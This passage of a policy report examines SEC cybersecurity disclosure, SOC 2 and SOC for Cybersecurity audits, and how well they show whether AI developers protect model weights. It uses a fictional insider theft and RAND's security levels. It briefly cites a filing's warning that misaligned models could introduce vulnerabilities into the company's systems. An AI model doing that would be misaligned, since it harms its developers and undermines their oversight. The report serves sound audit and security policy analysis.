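- their processes for assessing, identifying and managing material cybersecurity risks, in enough detail for a reasonable investor to understand them
- whether these processes are part of the company's wider risk management, and whether they cover risks from service providers
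- whether the company uses assessors, consultants, auditors or other third parties in these processes
- whether cybersecurity risks have materially affected the company or are reasonably likely to
- how the board oversees these risks, and what role and expertise management has

Companies also had to report a material incident within four business days of deciding it was material, with a limited exception for national security and public safety.

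The SEC did not require an independent check of the description. Two commenters suggested making companies disclose whether a third party had audited their cybersecurity programs, but the SEC declined. A company must say whether it uses outside experts, but needn't name them or describe their work. A company with a clean SOC for Cybersecurity opinion could therefore write much the same sentence about outside experts as one that had hired a consultant for a day's advice.

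The final rule also required less than the SEC had first proposed. Commenters warned that detailed descriptions would help attackers, and the SEC agreed that extensive disclosure could. It dropped proposed items on preventing and detecting incidents, on recovery plans, and on changes made after earlier incidents. The AICPA's appendix had matched the first two of these to DC19, the criterion on key security policies, so a description that follows the AICPA's criteria would still have to cover them.

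The SEC's proposed rule had listed intellectual property theft among the risks for companies to discuss. The SEC removed the list from the rule's text so that it would not seem to dictate security policy, but kept it as guidance. It also explained that a company could judge the theft of its intellectual property to be material before suffering any harm, if it foresaw that the thief would sell the information. On that reasoning, a public company might have to report a theft of model weights before the thief passed them on. The duty to report would not help if the company never noticed the theft.

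### What companies wrote without an audit

Haapamäki and Sihvonen, in *Mandatory cybersecurity disclosure* (2026), analyzed 3,440 of the descriptions that companies filed in 2024, the first year of the requirement. The descriptions averaged 739 words. Companies worth more than $10 billion wrote about 900 words and the smallest about 500.

The rule produced new information. Companies had already discussed cybersecurity in the risk factors section of their annual reports, mostly in general warnings about what an attack could do. They left that section about the same length and typically added 29 sentences on how they manage the risk. About 43% of the new sentences covered processes for handling risk, 20% covered the board and 13% covered management's role. Only 2%, or less than one sentence in a typical description, covered the outside assessors, auditors and consultants that companies use.

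Much of the text was general, with about five specific details, such as names, numbers and dates, per hundred words. The researchers also had a language model summarize each description and treated the reduction in length as a measure of redundancy. By this measure, 59% of the average description was redundant. The test is rough because a summary can omit useful details along with the padding. An earlier study found a higher figure, 79%, for the section in which managers discuss their financial results.

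Companies that had previously disclosed an attack did not write longer or more specific descriptions than others, after the researchers accounted for differences such as size and industry. Haapamäki and Sihvonen suggested that the rule had set a minimum that every company met, whatever its history. Readers would therefore struggle to tell from the length or detail of a description which companies had been attacked.

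Haapamäki and Sihvonen also found little reaction from investors. In a subset of 1,204 filings, longer or more specific descriptions did not lead to larger share price movements or more trading over the three days around publication. Analysts' questions about cybersecurity on earnings calls also did not increase measurably compared with those at foreign companies outside the rule. The study covers only one year, and readers may learn to make better use of the descriptions.

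The researchers also interviewed four experts, three of them from the cybersecurity industry. The experts thought that companies had written the descriptions mainly to comply, and that the benefit was better internal documentation and oversight.

### Why so few companies seem to use it

People do confuse the two reports, but this probably explains only a small part of the low uptake. If confusion were the main cause, the people who understood the difference best should have seen more demand. But in Makhija's survey, auditors rated demand for SOC for Cybersecurity lower than vendor managers and senior executives did. Low uptake may also cause some of the confusion, because people have little reason to learn about a report they are rarely asked for.

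Cost is harder to judge without prices for SOC for Cybersecurity. Companies pay large fees for other SOC audits when these bring in business, and the results for smaller technology companies suggest that this isn't limited to companies as large as Alphabet. A company that already has a SOC 2 report could reuse some of the work. Cost probably matters mostly because the return is uncertain. A company can compare the price of a SOC 2 examination with the value of the contracts that depend on it, but it can't make that comparison for SOC for Cybersecurity.

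The SEC filings offer some evidence that fear of lawsuits discourages companies from describing their security in detail. Companies whose previous annual reports contained more legal language wrote shorter and less specific descriptions, and the experts thought that worries about litigation encouraged vagueness. The effect on length was small, with an extra percentage point of legal words in the earlier report associated with a description about 4% shorter. Legal language is also an imperfect measure of the risk of being sued.

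Public companies now have to publish a description of their security, which weakens the objection to publishing one that follows the AICPA's criteria. But publishing a SOC for Cybersecurity report would add legal risk, because shareholders' lawyers could also quote management's assertion that the controls were effective. That risk is a reason to keep the report private, but not to avoid the examination.

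The evidence better fits the explanation that no reader insists on the report. SOC 2 is voluntary too, but a large customer can refuse to sign a contract without it. Schoenfeld found SOC audits concentrated in the industries where customers have this power. Which firm audited a company's finances made no significant difference, so there was no sign that any one big accounting firm was creating the demand by promoting SOC audits to its clients.

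Shareholders seldom have the same power. Someone who owns a few shares can sell them but can't make the company hire an auditor. The SEC could have required an audit on behalf of all investors but chose not to. Directors can order an examination, but they don't have to publish the results.

It is less clear that outsiders would demand the report if they could. The SEC received more than 150 comment letters on its proposal, and investor groups asked for better disclosure in theirs. But in its account of the comments, the SEC mentions only two commenters who wanted companies to disclose whether a third party had audited their programs, and a few others who wanted independent assessments to quantify the risk. In experiments, investors often respond well to assurance when researchers show it to them, but few seem to have asked for it in their comments on this proposal.

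Uptake is also often low for voluntary audits that companies know well. Schoenfeld cited earlier studies which found that about 23% of private US companies chose to have their financial statements audited, and that 13% of public companies exempt from an audit of their financial reporting controls chose to have one. This suggests that better marketing alone is unlikely to make SOC for Cybersecurity common.

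## What AI developers publish about their security

AI developers pay for outside audits of their security, mainly the kinds that business customers request. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all report a SOC 2 examination on their public pages. None of them mentions SOC for Cybersecurity there, although a company could have commissioned a private report.

### Which attestations and certificates they hold

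The table below draws on a help page about Anthropic's commercial products, on OpenAI's *Security & privacy*, and on xAI's *Security*, an FAQ for programmers who use its Grok models.

| Developer | SOC 2 | Main ISO certificates | What they cover | Who may read them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Type 1 and Type 2 | 27001, 42001 | Commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the API | People who request copies through its trust portal |
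| OpenAI | Type 2 | 27001, 27701, 42001 | The API and business versions of ChatGPT; ISO 42001 also covers consumer products and models | SOC 2: customers with a portal account; ISO 27001: anyone |
| xAI | Type 2 | None mentioned | Not stated | Customers who have signed a confidentiality agreement |

An ISO certificate confirms that a company's management system meets an international standard. ISO 27001 covers information security, ISO 27701 covers privacy, and ISO 42001 covers how a company manages its development and use of AI. A certificate is usually a page or two long and identifies the standard and the scope. Unlike a SOC 2 Type 2 report, it does not include test results or a detailed description of the company's system.

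OpenAI gives the most detail about scope. According to its *Trust Portal*, the latest SOC 2 report covers the year to June 30, 2026, and the previous one covered the first half of 2025, so there is no gap. Both reports apply the criteria for security, availability, confidentiality and privacy. Its *Product compliance status* (2026) lists eight enterprise products, including the API and the coding assistant Codex. SOC 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 27701 all cover six of these products, and two of the three cover the others.

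The computers on which OpenAI trains its models aren't a product, so a list of products can't show whether the auditor examined them. The same page lists FedRAMP approval at the low and moderate levels for two versions for government customers. FedRAMP is the US government's program for vetting cloud services, and its levels reflect how much harm a failure would do to the government agency, not how valuable the model is to a thief.

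OpenAI's ISO 42001 certificate has the widest scope, because it covers the company's models as well as its products. But a company can manage AI responsibly in most respects and still have weak defenses against spies. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* cites the company's own ISO 42001 certificate as an example of "independent validation of our risk frameworks". That wording is fair if it means that someone checked how Anthropic manages risk, but the certificate doesn't show that anyone tried to steal the weights and failed.

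A Texas state document gives a better idea of what Anthropic's SOC 2 report covers. Texas vets cloud services before its agencies may use them, and the Texas Department of Information Resources' *Texas Risk and Authorization Management Program Certification* (2026) says that Claude for Enterprise and the API run in a production environment assessed under SOC 2 Type 2. A model has to be loaded onto servers before it can answer customers, so that environment presumably holds the weights of the models on sale. The SOC 2 report may therefore be relevant to the risk of those weights being stolen. Unreleased models and researchers' working copies may be stored elsewhere. The safeguards that the certificate describes, such as keeping each organization's data separate, are meant to protect customers.

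xAI publishes less about its audits. A second page, SpaceXSI's *Trust & Security*, which uses a newer name for the company, describes more than 30 security practices. They include weekly scans for vulnerabilities, yearly staff training, and a yearly attempt by outside specialists to break into the production application. The page does not mention an attestation, a certificate or model weights.

### How to read the companies' wording

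xAI describes itself as "SOC 2 Type 2 compliant", and OpenAI says it "has undergone" an examination. Neither phrase reveals whether the auditor gave a clean opinion. SOC 2 has no pass mark, and a company that received a qualified opinion would also have undergone an examination. OpenAI adds that the auditor's evaluation was to confirm that its controls align with industry standards, which suggests a favorable result. Only someone with the report can check this and read the exceptions.

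Some entries on these lists involve no outside check. OpenAI says the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, has "evaluated" its products through a public registry called STAR, but OpenAI's badge for the entry reads "Level One Self-Assessment". At this level, a company answers a standard questionnaire about its own controls, and the public can get the answers more easily than a SOC 2 report. Cloud Security Alliance's *Listings for xAI* shows that xAI has had such a questionnaire in the registry since January 2026.

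### Who can read the SOC 2 reports

Even people who obtain a SOC 2 report usually can't discuss it in public. Salesforce offers OpenAI's report through its own compliance site. According to Salesforce's *SOC 2 Report* page, readers must keep the contents confidential unless they are already public, the reader learned them independently, or the law compels disclosure. OpenAI can enforce the agreement itself. A customer that found a worrying exception could ask OpenAI about it or take its business elsewhere, but could not warn anyone else.

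Salesforce applies similar terms to a SOC 2 report on Azure OpenAI, the service through which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models in its own cloud. Microsoft's servers therefore hold copies of some OpenAI weights, and a reader would need both reports to know how well the weights are protected.

StackPosture, a website that tracks companies' security credentials, recorded in June 2026 that anyone could download a SOC 3 report from OpenAI's portal, but OpenAI's own list of accreditations doesn't include the report. If the report is available, it gives the public an auditor's opinion on OpenAI's controls, with the usual limits of a SOC 3 report.

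### METR's published report

METR has published its full SOC 2 report, *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2® Type 1)*, on its website. METR is a nonprofit with about 30 staff that works closely with AI developers and assesses whether AI systems could cause catastrophic harm by acting autonomously. Developers trust it with secrets, which can include the performance or even the existence of unreleased models.

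Insight Assurance, an audit firm in Florida, gave a clean opinion on METR's description and on the design of its controls as of August 1, 2025. The report is public, but it still has the usual SOC 2 restriction on who should use it, and the auditor did not write it for other readers.

The examination covered the platform METR uses to test AI models, including the databases of results and the service that passes requests to the companies' models. It left out the areas where METR's programmers try out new code. It also left out Amazon Web Services, which hosts the platform, so the opinion rests on the assumption that Amazon guards its buildings and destroys old equipment properly.

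A reader can learn a good deal about METR's rules:

- METR removes a departing employee's access within three days.
- It installs critical security patches within three days and others within seven.
- It reviews who has access to its systems every quarter.
- Senior managers brief the board on cybersecurity risk at least once a year.

The report also names the software METR uses for logging in, storing passwords and detecting intruders, and includes a diagram of its network. A SOC for Cybersecurity description would not need to include this much detail. METR evidently decided that the risk of these details helping an attacker was acceptable.

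This is a Type 1 report, so it states METR's three-day limit for removing access but doesn't show whether METR met it for the last person who left. The number of controls in the report is a poor measure of security because the same control can be listed more than once. Continuous scanning for vulnerabilities, for example, appears under eight criteria.

METR chose only the security category, although keeping developers' secrets is a large part of its job. Security controls such as encryption and restricted access help protect those secrets, but the auditor did not apply the additional criteria for confidentiality. According to the description, METR has protected sensitive information with code names, limits on sharing information within teams, and encryption on users' own devices. None of these appears in the list that matches controls to criteria, so a reader can't tell how much they affected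 the auditor's conclusion.

The report is an example of openness, not of weight protection. METR's platform sends requests to models that AI companies run, and the report does not state that METR holds those companies' weights. A developer would take a greater risk by publishing the same kind of detail, because it would reveal how it protects weights that foreign governments may want. It could publish a SOC 2 report with the network diagram and product names removed, if its auditor agreed.

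### What developers say about their weights

OpenAI says on its security page that it is committed to protecting "our customer and user data, models, and products". If "models" includes weights, this is a commitment to protect them, but it doesn't specify an attacker or a standard. The audits described below it cover the infrastructure for particular products.

Developers are more specific in the safety documents they publish about their most capable models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced more than 100 security controls intended to make the weights harder to steal. One limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the files are so large, the limit makes copying them slow. For example, copying two terabytes at ten megabytes a second takes more than two days, which gives the security team time to notice and cut the connection.

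In its safety policy at the time, Anthropic also said it aimed to stop most of the attackers it identified, including criminal groups, but not state programs that targeted the company specifically. This tells the public more about the security of the weights than a list of certificates does, because readers can see which attackers the company did not expect to stop. But the policy was the company's own account, published without an auditor's opinion.

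Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which the company revised twice in 2025, recommends a level of security for each dangerous capability that a model might develop. The levels come from a scale by the research organization RAND, which ranks security by the attackers it can stop, from amateur hackers to the most capable states. These recommendations give readers a standard to hold the company to, but they don't show whether the company has met it.

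Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek have both published the weights of major models for anyone to download. Theft of those weights is no longer a concern once they are released, but the companies' security still matters before release and for any models they keep private.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, made some of these statements compulsory. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue that trains a model using more than a set amount of computing power must publish a safety framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorized copying or changes by insiders or outsiders. The developer may remove details to protect trade secrets or its own security. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about how it follows the framework, and the state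 can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation.

SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. A developer that discovered a stolen copy before anyone had misused it might have nothing to report under that provision.

In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to adequately protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Under the code, each company sets a security goal that names the attackers its defenses should stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. SOC for Cybersecurity doesn't require such a goal. However, companies send the full documents they prepare under the code to the EU's AI Office, and the public may see only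 summaries.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to bring it close to California's law. Its requirements are due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

None of the three requires an accountant's attestation that the weights are secure. California's law requires companies to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards, and the EU code refers to outside security reviews. A company could satisfy either by hiring a security consultant and never publishing the findings. The laws therefore lead companies to say more in public about their weights, but don't provide an independent opinion on whether those statements are true.

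### Anthropic's filing to go public

Anthropic now has to address investors as well as customers and regulators. On October 26, it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the SEC, which a company must do before first selling shares to the public.

According to Zhou (2026), in *The China Clause*, a newsletter about Chinese technology, the filing describes model weights as high-value targets for state-sponsored espionage and theft. It also warns that outsiders have tried to copy Anthropic's models by sending them large numbers of questions and learning from the answers. Protecting the weight files would not prevent this kind of copying, because it doesn't require access to them.

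Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Claude writes a large and growing share of Anthropic's code, and that the company also warns in its S-1 filing that misaligned models could "introduce vulnerabilities into our systems". An auditor who checks which employees can reach the weights would also need to check what the company's AI systems can reach and who reviews the code they write.

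Nolan also reported a warning that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Huang and Murthy found that investors may prefer insurance to an outside examination, but investors in an AI developer may not be able to count on insurance for the worst losses. That would make evidence about prevention more valuable to them.

These passages warn about what could go wrong, and companies have good reason to include as many warnings as they can. Investors can sue over a registration statement that is materially false or leaves out something important, but seldom over a risk that it described clearly. About 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages cover risks. A long list of risks doesn't show how well the company's defenses work, and the independent auditor's opinion in a prospectus covers the financial statements, not the section on risks.

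Once Anthropic is a public company, the SEC's 2023 rule will require it to describe its cybersecurity processes in its annual reports, again without an independent check. If it also commissioned a SOC for Cybersecurity report, investors could compare the two. Anthropic would find it hard to justify cybersecurity objectives that covered only ordinary criminals after telling investors that states want to steal its weights.

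## One model-weight case under SOC for Cybersecurity and SOC 2

An invented theft can show what the public would learn about an AI developer's weights from SOC 2 and SOC for Cybersecurity. The company, Wexcombe AI, is also fictional, as are its models and staff.

Wexcombe sells access to a model called Heron through an online service. Its researchers are developing a more capable model, Kestrel, which the company has not released. The servers that handle customers' requests hold Heron's weights. A research cluster (a large group of linked computers) holds Kestrel's weights and a second copy of Heron's. Wexcombe rents the servers and the cluster from the same cloud provider.

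On a Saturday in May, a research engineer copies Kestrel to a personal storage account. The engineer is one of 140 employees who can read the files on the research cluster, and nobody has to approve a copy. Kestrel takes up one terabyte, so at 100 megabytes a second the transfer takes less than three hours. The security team discovers the copy in July while investigating an unexplained peak in network traffic. The engineer hands over the account and denies making other copies, but Wexcombe can't verify the denial. From August, the company requires a second person to approve any copy of model weights.

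### What the SOC 2 report would cover

Wexcombe's SOC 2 Type 2 report for the calendar year covers the service its customers use. Customers don't use the research cluster, so management leaves it out of the system description. The auditor finds that the service's controls worked and gives a clean opinion. The SOC 2 incident rule applies only to the system in the description, so management doesn't have to mention the theft of Kestrel.

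Part of the research cluster could still fall within the examination. If Wexcombe includes the confidentiality category, the AICPA expects the system to include every component involved in collecting, using, keeping or disposing of confidential information the service relies on. The research cluster holds a copy of Heron's weights, which could count as such information if Wexcombe has designated them as confidential. Kestrel would probably remain outside the examination because the service doesn't use it yet.

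The customer service and the research cluster may also share a login system, which the auditor would test. But the engineer logged in properly, so that test would not expose the weakness. The cluster had no approval rule, and an auditor examining only the customer service would have no reason to look for one.

The public would see a line on Wexcombe's website about its SOC 2 Type 2 report. Customers could read the report and still not learn of the theft. The clean opinion would be incomplete evidence even about Heron, because the engineer could have taken Heron from the research cluster just as easily. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a study of how to protect weights from different kinds of thief, warned that thorough security is no help if a less secure copy exists elsewhere.

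Wexcombe could include the research cluster in its SOC 2 examination. Customers would then see the auditor's tests of it, and management would have to disclose the theft because it resulted from a badly designed control. The public still couldn't read the report.

### How Wexcombe might describe its program

An entity-wide SOC for Cybersecurity examination would include the research cluster by default. What management wrote would determine how much the public learned about it. For five of the description criteria, the table gives two invented answers that management could write, both true of Wexcombe at the end of the year.

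| Criterion | A vague answer | A more informative answer |
|---|---|---|
| DC2, sensitive information | "Customer data, employee records and intellectual property" | "Customer data, employee records, and the weights of our released and unreleased models" |
| DC3, objectives | "Protect confidential information from unauthorized access" | "Prevent employees and criminal groups from copying model weights" |
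| DC5, inherent risk | "We use cloud services and have a growing technical staff" | "We keep all weights on rented computers. The number of employees who can read unreleased weights rose from 60 to 140 this year" |
| DC12, vendors | "We assess our important vendors every year" | "We review our cloud provider's SOC 2 report every year and hold the encryption keys ourselves. The provider's administrators could still reach weights in use" |
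| DC19, key policies | "We restrict and log access according to business need" | "Since August, two people must approve any copy of model weights" |

An auditor might object that "intellectual property" is too general for DC2 when one type of file is worth more than the rest of the company's information. The answers to the other criteria are harder to challenge, because those criteria require only the main facts or a description of a process.

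The informative answers, such as the figure of 140 employees, would give a specialist something to assess without helping a thief much. Some experts RAND interviewed insisted that weights can't be secure unless a company cuts the number of people with access, for instance to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. A reader who knew the figure of 140 could at least ask Wexcombe why so many people needed access.

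An informative answer on vendors under DC12 would also tell readers whether Wexcombe used confidential computing, in which special hardware protects data while a processor is working on it. Encryption normally protects stored files, but a computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step for weight security, though in mid-2024 RAND considered it not yet ready for production.

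Management should also explain under DC19 whether weights can leave the research cluster. According to a talk published by FAR.AI, *Security: Datacenter & Model Weight*, AI developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops. A policy that covered only the cluster would miss those copies.

### Whether DC6 would force Wexcombe to disclose the theft

Wexcombe identified the theft in July, within the 12 months that DC6 covers, so management must disclose it if it significantly impaired a cybersecurity objective. Whether the theft did so is debatable if the objective is only to "protect confidential information from unauthorized access".

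Management might offer three arguments, none of them strong. The first is that the engineer was authorized to read the weights, but permission to use them at work doesn't include permission to take them home. The second is that the company recovered the copy, but Wexcombe can't show that this was the only one. The third is that Kestrel is only one of several research models, but if it is the company's most capable model, losing control of it is a serious failure of confidentiality, whatever happens to the others.

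An auditor would therefore have good grounds to insist on disclosure, but the wording of DC6 doesn't guarantee it. The case for disclosure would be much clearer if Wexcombe's stated objective were to prevent employees from copying weights, and much weaker if its objectives covered only customer data.

US securities law would apply a different test if Wexcombe had publicly traded shares. The SEC cited harm to a company's competitiveness or reputation as an example of a material effect, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2023). A rival with a copy of Kestrel could harm Wexcombe's competitiveness, so the theft could be material to investors even if no cybersecurity objective covered it. An auditor who knew that Wexcombe had reported the theft to the SEC would be unlikely to accept its absence from the description without a very good explanation.

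A disclosure under DC6 could be short. Wexcombe might write that it discovered in July that an employee had copied an unreleased model in May, that it had recovered one copy but could not rule out others, and that it now required two people to approve copies. This would cover the nature, timing, extent and disposition of the incident without identifying the employee or the storage system.

None of this would help readers if nobody discovered the theft. RAND noted that most advanced persistent threats (skilled attackers who hide inside a network) go undiscovered for years.

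The theft would also affect the opinion on the controls. For seven months, one employee could copy Kestrel without anyone's approval. The opinion covers the whole year, so the auditor would probably give at least a qualified opinion despite the new rule in August.

Management could then decide not to publish the report. It could also switch to a design-only examination as of December 31, by which time the approval rule exists, and might receive a clean opinion. The description would still have to include the theft if it met the conditions in DC6, but anyone who read only the opinion would not learn of it.

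### RAND's five security levels

Wexcombe's objective would be easier to judge if it specified an attacker. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at AI companies and government specialists. It defined five security levels by the attackers a system can probably stop. Each level includes all the protections of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Examples of protections |
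|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, logs of who has opened sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target | Weights kept only on servers, monitoring of copies across the network |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, well-funded terrorists and disgruntled employees | Approval by more than one person, software that lets staff use weights with less risk of copying |
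| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, isolated storage |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely separate network, except for weights in production use |

The theft of Kestrel falls under SL3. RAND left insiders out of SL2, although it called them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. Even if Wexcombe had had every SL2 protection, an employee could still have stolen Kestrel.

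RAND also distinguished two levels of state effort. SL4 covers the kind of operation that a leading state can carry out more than 100 times a year, while SL5 covers the few operations it gives top priority. A company that says it can withstand "state attackers" may mean only SL4, while readers assume SL5.

The levels are less exact about what a company must do. RAND offered its lists of protections as information for security teams and said they were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require, but they disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 protections would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable.

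A later RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), renamed the original five levels weight security levels (WSL1 to WSL5) and added five insight security levels for the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. A company might aim for WSL4 but only the second insight level. The engineer who took Kestrel also knows how Wexcombe trained it and could explain the main techniques to a rival in conversation, which an objective that covers only weights would not address.

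### How three objectives lead to the same opinion

Suppose that nobody steals anything from Wexcombe the following year, and consider three objectives that management might adopt:

| Objective | RAND level | What the auditor would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Protect confidential information | Not stated | Whether the company restricts access, removes former employees' accounts and encrypts files |
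| Stop theft of weights by employees and criminal groups | SL3 | Whether an employee could copy weights alone, and whether security staff would notice an attempt |
| Stop theft of weights by a state | SL4 or SL5 | Whether the defenses would hold against attackers who know of software flaws that nobody else has found |

The auditor could give a clean opinion, in the same words, on any of these objectives. The opening paragraphs of the AICPA's model report name the criteria but refer to the objectives only as "the entity's cybersecurity objectives". Wexcombe could even use the trust services criteria in all three cases.

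A reader therefore has to find the objective in management's description before relying on the opinion. If the objective is to protect confidential information, a clean opinion might mean only that Wexcombe has sound ordinary controls. If the objective specifies SL3, the same opinion implies that the auditor found the defenses adequate against someone like the engineer who took Kestrel.

If management's objective is to stop a state from stealing the weights, an auditor who accepted RAND's 2024 conclusion about SL5 would have to refuse a clean opinion or ask management to lower the objective. SL4 is a more realistic objective, but the auditor would have to take a position on a question that divides specialists.

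### What favors the examination

The examination's entity-wide scope is useful because many ways of stealing weights begin far from the server that holds the model. RAND identified 38 methods, including bribing staff, placing a spy among job applicants, breaking into a building and attacking a supplier. An auditor who looked only at Wexcombe's customer service could miss the hiring process for researchers or the security of the research office, but an entity-wide examination should cover both.

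An independent party would also check Wexcombe's public statements about its weights, such as the rule that two people must approve every copy. A developer's own safety framework lacks that check.

Under DC6, management would have to answer a specific question about thefts every year the company had an examination. After a serious theft, Wexcombe would have to disclose it, persuade the auditor that it was not significant, or deceive the auditor. This is more demanding than saying nothing on its website, although the company could still withhold the finished report.

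Unlike SOC 2, SOC for Cybersecurity also lets management choose criteria that suit model weights. An industry body could write criteria for protecting weights, and accountants could use them without waiting for the AICPA to revise its own.

Wexcombe could lose most of these advantages by narrowing the scope to its customer service and writing vague answers.

### Objections and the best replies to them

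The public would not see the auditor's tests or the exceptions. The best reason for withholding them is that a full list of exceptions would be especially dangerous for weights, because a thief may need only one route out of the network. Wexcombe could give detailed results to its board and a regulator while the public relied on the auditor's opinion. That danger is a persuasive reason to withhold technical details, but not to withhold whether an independent team had tried to copy the weights and failed.

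Management also sets the objectives. According to RAND, this matters more for AI developers than for most companies. Flexible frameworks let each organization decide what security it needs, which RAND considered reasonable when the organization is mainly responsible for its own economic well-being. But if Wexcombe judged that stopping a foreign state would cost more than Kestrel was worth to shareholders, it could set a modest objective that made commercial sense and left the public exposed.

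Defenders of the examination can answer that a published report includes the objective, so journalists, customers and rival developers could see that it excluded state attackers and ask why.

Accountants may lack the skills to judge defenses against the most advanced attackers. RAND's list of protections for SL4 includes testing by people with experience dealing with intelligence agencies. Few accounting firms are likely to employ many such people, and an auditor without them could mistake complete paperwork for strong security.

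The usual reply is that the accountant can hire specialists. The accountant would contribute independence, rules of evidence and the AICPA's quality program, under which others review the firm's work. This could work well at SL3, where an accountant can understand why no single employee should be able to copy a model. At SL4, the accountant would have to rely on specialists' judgment about attacks that may never have become public. The accountant would still be responsible for the opinion but might be unable to tell a cautious specialist from an overconfident one.

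An opinion on a whole company can also provide weaker evidence about its weights. Suppose Wexcombe has 300 controls, and 12 of them protect its weights. An auditor could spend most of the budget on payroll systems, laptops and backups, and readers couldn't tell how thoroughly the auditor tested the 12 they care about.

Wexcombe could reduce this problem by making the protection of weights a separate objective, so that the auditor would have to assess any failure against it. It could also commission an examination of its weights alone, wherever the company keeps them. An examination limited to the research cluster could miss a copy on an employee's laptop. The examination would also have to cover the staff, login systems and suppliers that could give someone access to the weights, or it would lose the advantage of a broad scope.

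### Three changes that would help

The most useful change would be to specify which attackers the company aims to stop. Under the present rules, Wexcombe could already state an objective of stopping attackers up to RAND's SL3, including employees with authorized access. The AICPA could encourage such statements by adding them to its guidance on DC3 and by asking auditors to repeat the objective in their opinion.

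A capable intelligence service can probably find out for itself where a company's defenses end, and knowing that the company aims for SL3 doesn't reveal how to get in. Companies may still worry that stating a level would show stronger attackers where those limits are. A more serious problem is that companies might lower their stated aims to be sure of a clean opinion, though readers could see that they had done so.

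Control criteria written for model weights would make auditors' opinions easier to compare. RAND's lists are a natural starting point, but someone would have to rewrite parts of them. The SL4 list includes hardware limits on how fast data can leave a system, which an auditor can check. It also includes a "significant investment in advanced security systems", which is much harder to assess because two auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same budget. The criteria would also need regular revision, since RAND expected its recommendations on AI-specific defenses to change rapidly.

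The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a project that has begun work on a technical standard for SL5, the highest level. The project has more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI companies, national security leaders and chip suppliers. It covers physical security, insiders and suppliers as well as computer networks. Wexcombe would need a similar standard for SL3 or SL4 much sooner. Anyone could also propose points of focus on weight theft during the AICPA's current consultation on the trust services criteria.

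The remaining change is a published scope map, which would show where a company uses its weights and which of those places the auditor examined. RAND considered five settings in which developers need to protect models. A map for Wexcombe could use the same five:

| Where Wexcombe uses weights | Models | SOC 2 | SOC for Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Kestrel | Outside | Inside |
| Research on trained models | Heron and Kestrel | Outside | Inside |
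| Internal use by staff | Kestrel | Outside | Inside |
| Service for customers | Heron | Inside | Inside |
| Computers run by other organizations | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |

The public could quickly see that the SOC 2 report did not cover Kestrel. Wexcombe could refer to "unreleased models" if the name was secret, and would not need to disclose where any computer is. The map should also state which controls the cloud provider performs and whether the auditor tested them or relied on the provider's own SOC 2 report. The auditor would have to check the map, because an incomplete one would be worse than having no map.

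### How a frontier AI audit would differ

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed a new kind of audit for companies that develop the most capable AI models. It would address model theft along with misuse, unintended behavior and wider social harms. Like an entity-wide SOC for Cybersecurity examination, it would cover the whole organization, including models the company uses only internally.

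Auditors would have more freedom to choose the criteria they audit against. They would verify the company's claims and also judge its practices against regulations and industry best practice. An auditor could report that Wexcombe met its own objective but fell short of what comparable developers do.

The proposal's four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, describe how much confidence an audit can provide, whereas RAND's security levels (SLs) concern the strength of the attacker. A company could therefore have an AAL-1 audit of SL4 defenses, or an AAL-2 audit of SL2 defenses.

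- AAL-1 represents the best of current practice in AI. Auditors depend heavily on information from the company and mainly assess particular systems. Brundage and colleagues recommended it as the starting point for frontier AI developers in general.
- AAL-2 gives auditors more access to confidential information, relies less on the company's statements and takes a broader view of the organization. They recommended it as a near-term goal for the leading companies.
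- AAL-3 and AAL-4 would leave still fewer assumptions unchecked. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered neither level feasible yet.

Like AAL-2, a full SOC for Cybersecurity examination has an auditor examine the organization and test the evidence behind management's claims. But its standard of reasonable assurance doesn't specify the same access. The AAL-2 proposal lists staff interviews, training processes, the internal workings of models and records of how the company allocates its computing power. Those records could help an auditor discover that Wexcombe had trained a model missing from its list of sensitive information. A SOC for Cybersecurity auditor could ask for them too, but the description criteria don't specifically mention them.

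Wexcombe could also keep its report on one calendar year on its website long after moving its research cluster to a new provider, whereas Brundage and colleagues wanted conclusions to expire when their assumptions no longer held. They wanted new reviews after major changes and automated monitoring between reviews.

Specifying the attacker considered, adopting criteria for weights and publishing a scope map would bring SOC for Cybersecurity closer to this proposal. These changes would not give auditors deeper access, keep the conclusions up to date or stop the company from choosing and paying its auditor. Brundage and colleagues called for research into other ways of paying auditors, and for a body to oversee them. SOC for Cybersecurity has the practical advantage that licensed firms can already perform it under established standards, whereas the proposed audit still needs more auditors and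 a system for accrediting them.

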